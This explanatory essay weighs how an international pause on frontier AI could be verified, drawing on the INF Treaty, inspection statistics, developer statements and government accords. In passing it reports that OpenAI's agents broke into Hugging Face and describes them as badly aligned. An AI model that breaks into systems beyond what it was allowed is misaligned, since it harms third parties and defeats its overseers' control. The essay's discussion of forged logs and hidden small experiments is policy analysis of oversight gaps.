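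Inspectors would also need to know what the registered chips were doing. One approach is for operators to log all their work and for inspectors to rerun a random sample of it to check the logs. Suppose 1% of the chips are secretly training a forbidden model, and inspectors check 300 chips at random. The chance that they miss every chip training the model is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, whether the country has a hundred thousand chips or ten million. This assumes that a check always reveals forbidden work. Ensuring that is the hard part, because an operator who can forge the logs will pass.

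The Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) discusses two further difficulties. First, inspectors who see enough to rule out cheating may also see trade or military secrets. Second, a developer can show that it did permitted work by producing the records, but to show that it did no forbidden work, it has to account for all its chips all the time. The report still concludes that verification may be workable.

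It also covers checks that rely on people, including inspectors and access to a developer's staff. Someone working on a secret project may report it. If the project employs 200 people, and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 87%. With 20 people, the chance is 18%. AI that does more research by itself makes a pause more urgent, but it also reduces the number of people a secret project needs, which weakens one of the best ways to verify a pause.

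Small experiments are the biggest gap in verifying a pause. A thousand chips use about 1.4 megawatts, which would not stand out in an industrial district, and the research on AI supervision by Anthropic's nine agents cost only about $18,000. An agreement that stopped only the largest training runs would let this work continue, and so might achieve little. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates from his modelling that delaying one pre-training run by six weeks while research continues would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the true delay would be slightly longer.

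Lifland prefers a cap on the computing power that companies may use for AI research and development. The cap would cover small experiments, but inspectors would have to distinguish research from serving customers on the same chips. Favaro and Clark are therefore right about how easily a developer could hide research, but the largest sites are more visible than their comparison with silos suggests.

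### The missile treaty as a precedent

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Favaro and Clark cite as evidence that verification is possible, was a simpler undertaking than an AI pause would be. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed it in December 1987, committing the United States and the Soviet Union to give up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By mid-1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them, 1,846 Soviet and 846 American.

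Each side declared how many missiles and launchers it had and where they were. Inspectors visited the sites to check the lists and watched the missiles being destroyed. They could then return to declared sites at short notice, up to 20 times a year at first. American inspectors also kept a permanent watch at the gates of a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Magna, Utah.

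The inspections at the Votkinsk missile factory are the closest parallel to verifying an AI pause. The factory made a permitted long-range missile, one stage of which closely resembled a stage of the banned SS-20. Inspectors could tell the two missiles apart by measuring what left the factory and X-raying it if necessary. But nobody can tell by looking at a chip whether it is running a model for customers or training a new one.

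The treaty was also easier to verify because it banned these missiles completely, so finding even one after the deadline proved a violation. An AI pause would probably let companies keep running existing models, so busy data centres would be legal and inspectors would have to look for forbidden work among the permitted work.

The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it, and after years of dispute the United States withdrew in August 2019. American officials also complained that China, which had never joined, was free to build such missiles.

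The treaty failed even though the United States believed it had detected the cheating. The treaty provided a commission where the two sides could discuss complaints, but no judge whose ruling both had to accept. The lack of a judge supports Favaro and Clark's demand for an adjudicator, and the complaint about China supports their demand that developers in several countries take part. Speed would matter even more for AI, because a developer might need only months of secret work to gain a decisive lead, while five years passed between the public accusation and the American withdrawal.

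Favaro and Clark say such regimes took decades to build and that "we don't have that long". Amodo finds the nuclear precedent more encouraging, arguing in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that verification technology made extraordinary cooperation on nuclear weapons possible and could let the United States and China pace AI without naively trusting each other. The INF Treaty supports both views. Bitter rivals accepted intrusive inspections, but they had begun negotiating in 1981 and could draw on earlier arms control talks.

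### What other developers have said

OpenAI published a report with its own view the day before the essay appeared. It said that the pace of AI should not be left to "any one lab, company, or special interest group" and that democratic governments must set the rules (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Favaro and Clark also don't want one company to decide, but they start from what developers could agree on and check among themselves.

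After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company moved closer to Anthropic's position. Altman said developers might have to pace AI to give society time to protect itself, and told reporters he had discussed this with White House officials. Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced that AI might one day accelerate frontier development so much that the world would have to control the pace. The company offered to help develop the tools to do so in an effort led by the US government.

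That announcement endorsed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei, Clark and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that no company or country wants to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing "automated AI development".

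The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said many of them "don't want a pause" but do want the option of one (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). One signatory, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily before the government got involved.

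Two weeks earlier Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed an international body, led by the United States, that could slow the whole industry if necessary. Google's official account had not commented on the employees' statement when Huxiu's article appeared, but DeepMind's chief strategy officer had signed it. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, whose chief scientist had also signed, objected the same day that predictions of doom and centralised regulation were more dangerous.

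These are all American companies or parts of them, and an agreement would also need to include Chinese developers. One of these is Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. In September 2025 its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the industry's ultimate aim was a superintelligence that could improve itself and surpass people. His statement gives American companies a reason to want proof that Chinese developers are pausing too before they stop their own work, though it doesn't show whether Alibaba would join a verified pause.

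### Amodei's call for a slowdown

On 12 September, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing the improvement of AI models. He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation. He also cited the Hugging Face break-in, arguing that a more capable but equally badly aligned group of agents could do catastrophic damage.

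He thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He thinks a slowdown would be useful now because researchers can learn far more from current models, so an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

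- Every frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, continuing access like that of an employee.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law would otherwise get in the way.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking the difficulty of verification seriously.

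Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for its rivals. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. They could see things that satellites cannot, such as which model researchers are using and for what. This could work well between American companies, which share a legal system. China and the United States are much less likely to let each other's evaluators work inside their laboratories.

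Karpf objects to letting the industry police itself because he thinks the companies' race for customers and investors is likely to produce the worst outcomes. The plan partly addresses this objection, since Amodei wants governments to require embedded evaluators at every frontier company.

In his November essay, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", although he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. That position is hard to reconcile with the June essay, in which Favaro and Clark called the option of a temporary pause good for the world and expected Anthropic to use it under the right conditions. Anthropic could still keep to the June position by slowing down, since Favaro and Clark wrote "slow down or temporarily pause". But other developers now have less reason to expect Anthropic to agree to a full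 halt.

Amodei suggests a much milder measure than a pause. For perhaps 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future frontier models. This proposal specifies the terms that the June essay left open. A new model would trigger the waiting period, which would end after a set number of days unless a qualified government agency extended it.

Lifland, who likes the idea, estimates that such a rule would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and delay AI that can do nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. These are medians with wide uncertainty, and he generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day version, which he expects would cause delays of about two and four weeks respectively if the company kept to it throughout.

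Lifland disagrees with Amodei mainly about how much time is needed to make superintelligence safe. He thinks it requires a slowdown of many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and therefore an agreement with China. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible to show that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China refused, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without falling behind. This plan would test whether China would agree, but the United States would give up part of its lead before it could verify what China was doing.

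### How governments have responded

President Trump rejected a slowdown in September, but by the end of the month he had reached a different agreement with the industry. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes voluntary commitments to internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Zuckerberg, who had opposed the July statement, spoke in support of these checks at the White House. Kanchwala's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* notes that the accord creates no legally binding rules, but Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force.

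These commitments concern how companies check their systems and don't limit how fast they develop them. Still, a company that has let in outside auditors has done part of the work needed to verify a slowdown.

The US government has already shown that it can restrict access to AI models. According to Nolan, Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. A government can easily see whether a model is on sale, but to enforce a pause in research, it would have to know what companies were doing with models they had not released.

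The most concrete step between the United States and China is a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which the White House announced in September during a Chinese state visit. Amodei welcomed it. A hotline helps governments avoid misunderstandings in a crisis, but it does not let either side inspect the other. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, 24 years before they signed the INF Treaty.

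The Toda Peace Institute argues that a coalition of democracies is not enough. It wants the United Nations General Assembly to begin a process on verifying frontier AI before the next major leap in capability. It also wants a body with wider legitimacy than such a coalition to certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. More countries would accept rules from this body, but the United States and China would still have to let it into their data centres.

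American politicians would have some public support for a slowdown. An Associated Press-NORC poll, cited by josefely (2026) in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, found that 64% of American adults think AI is developing too fast and 8% think it is developing too slowly. People have many reasons for thinking it is too fast, including worries about jobs and electricity use, so the poll doesn't show that they would accept a pause if they thought China might cheat.

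It is unclear what came of the conversations that Favaro and Clark planned in June, although they promised to publish the results. The main public steps since then have been a statement by employees, Amodei's essays and the White House accord. None of them settles who would decide whether a developer had broken a pause, or what the other developers could do about it.
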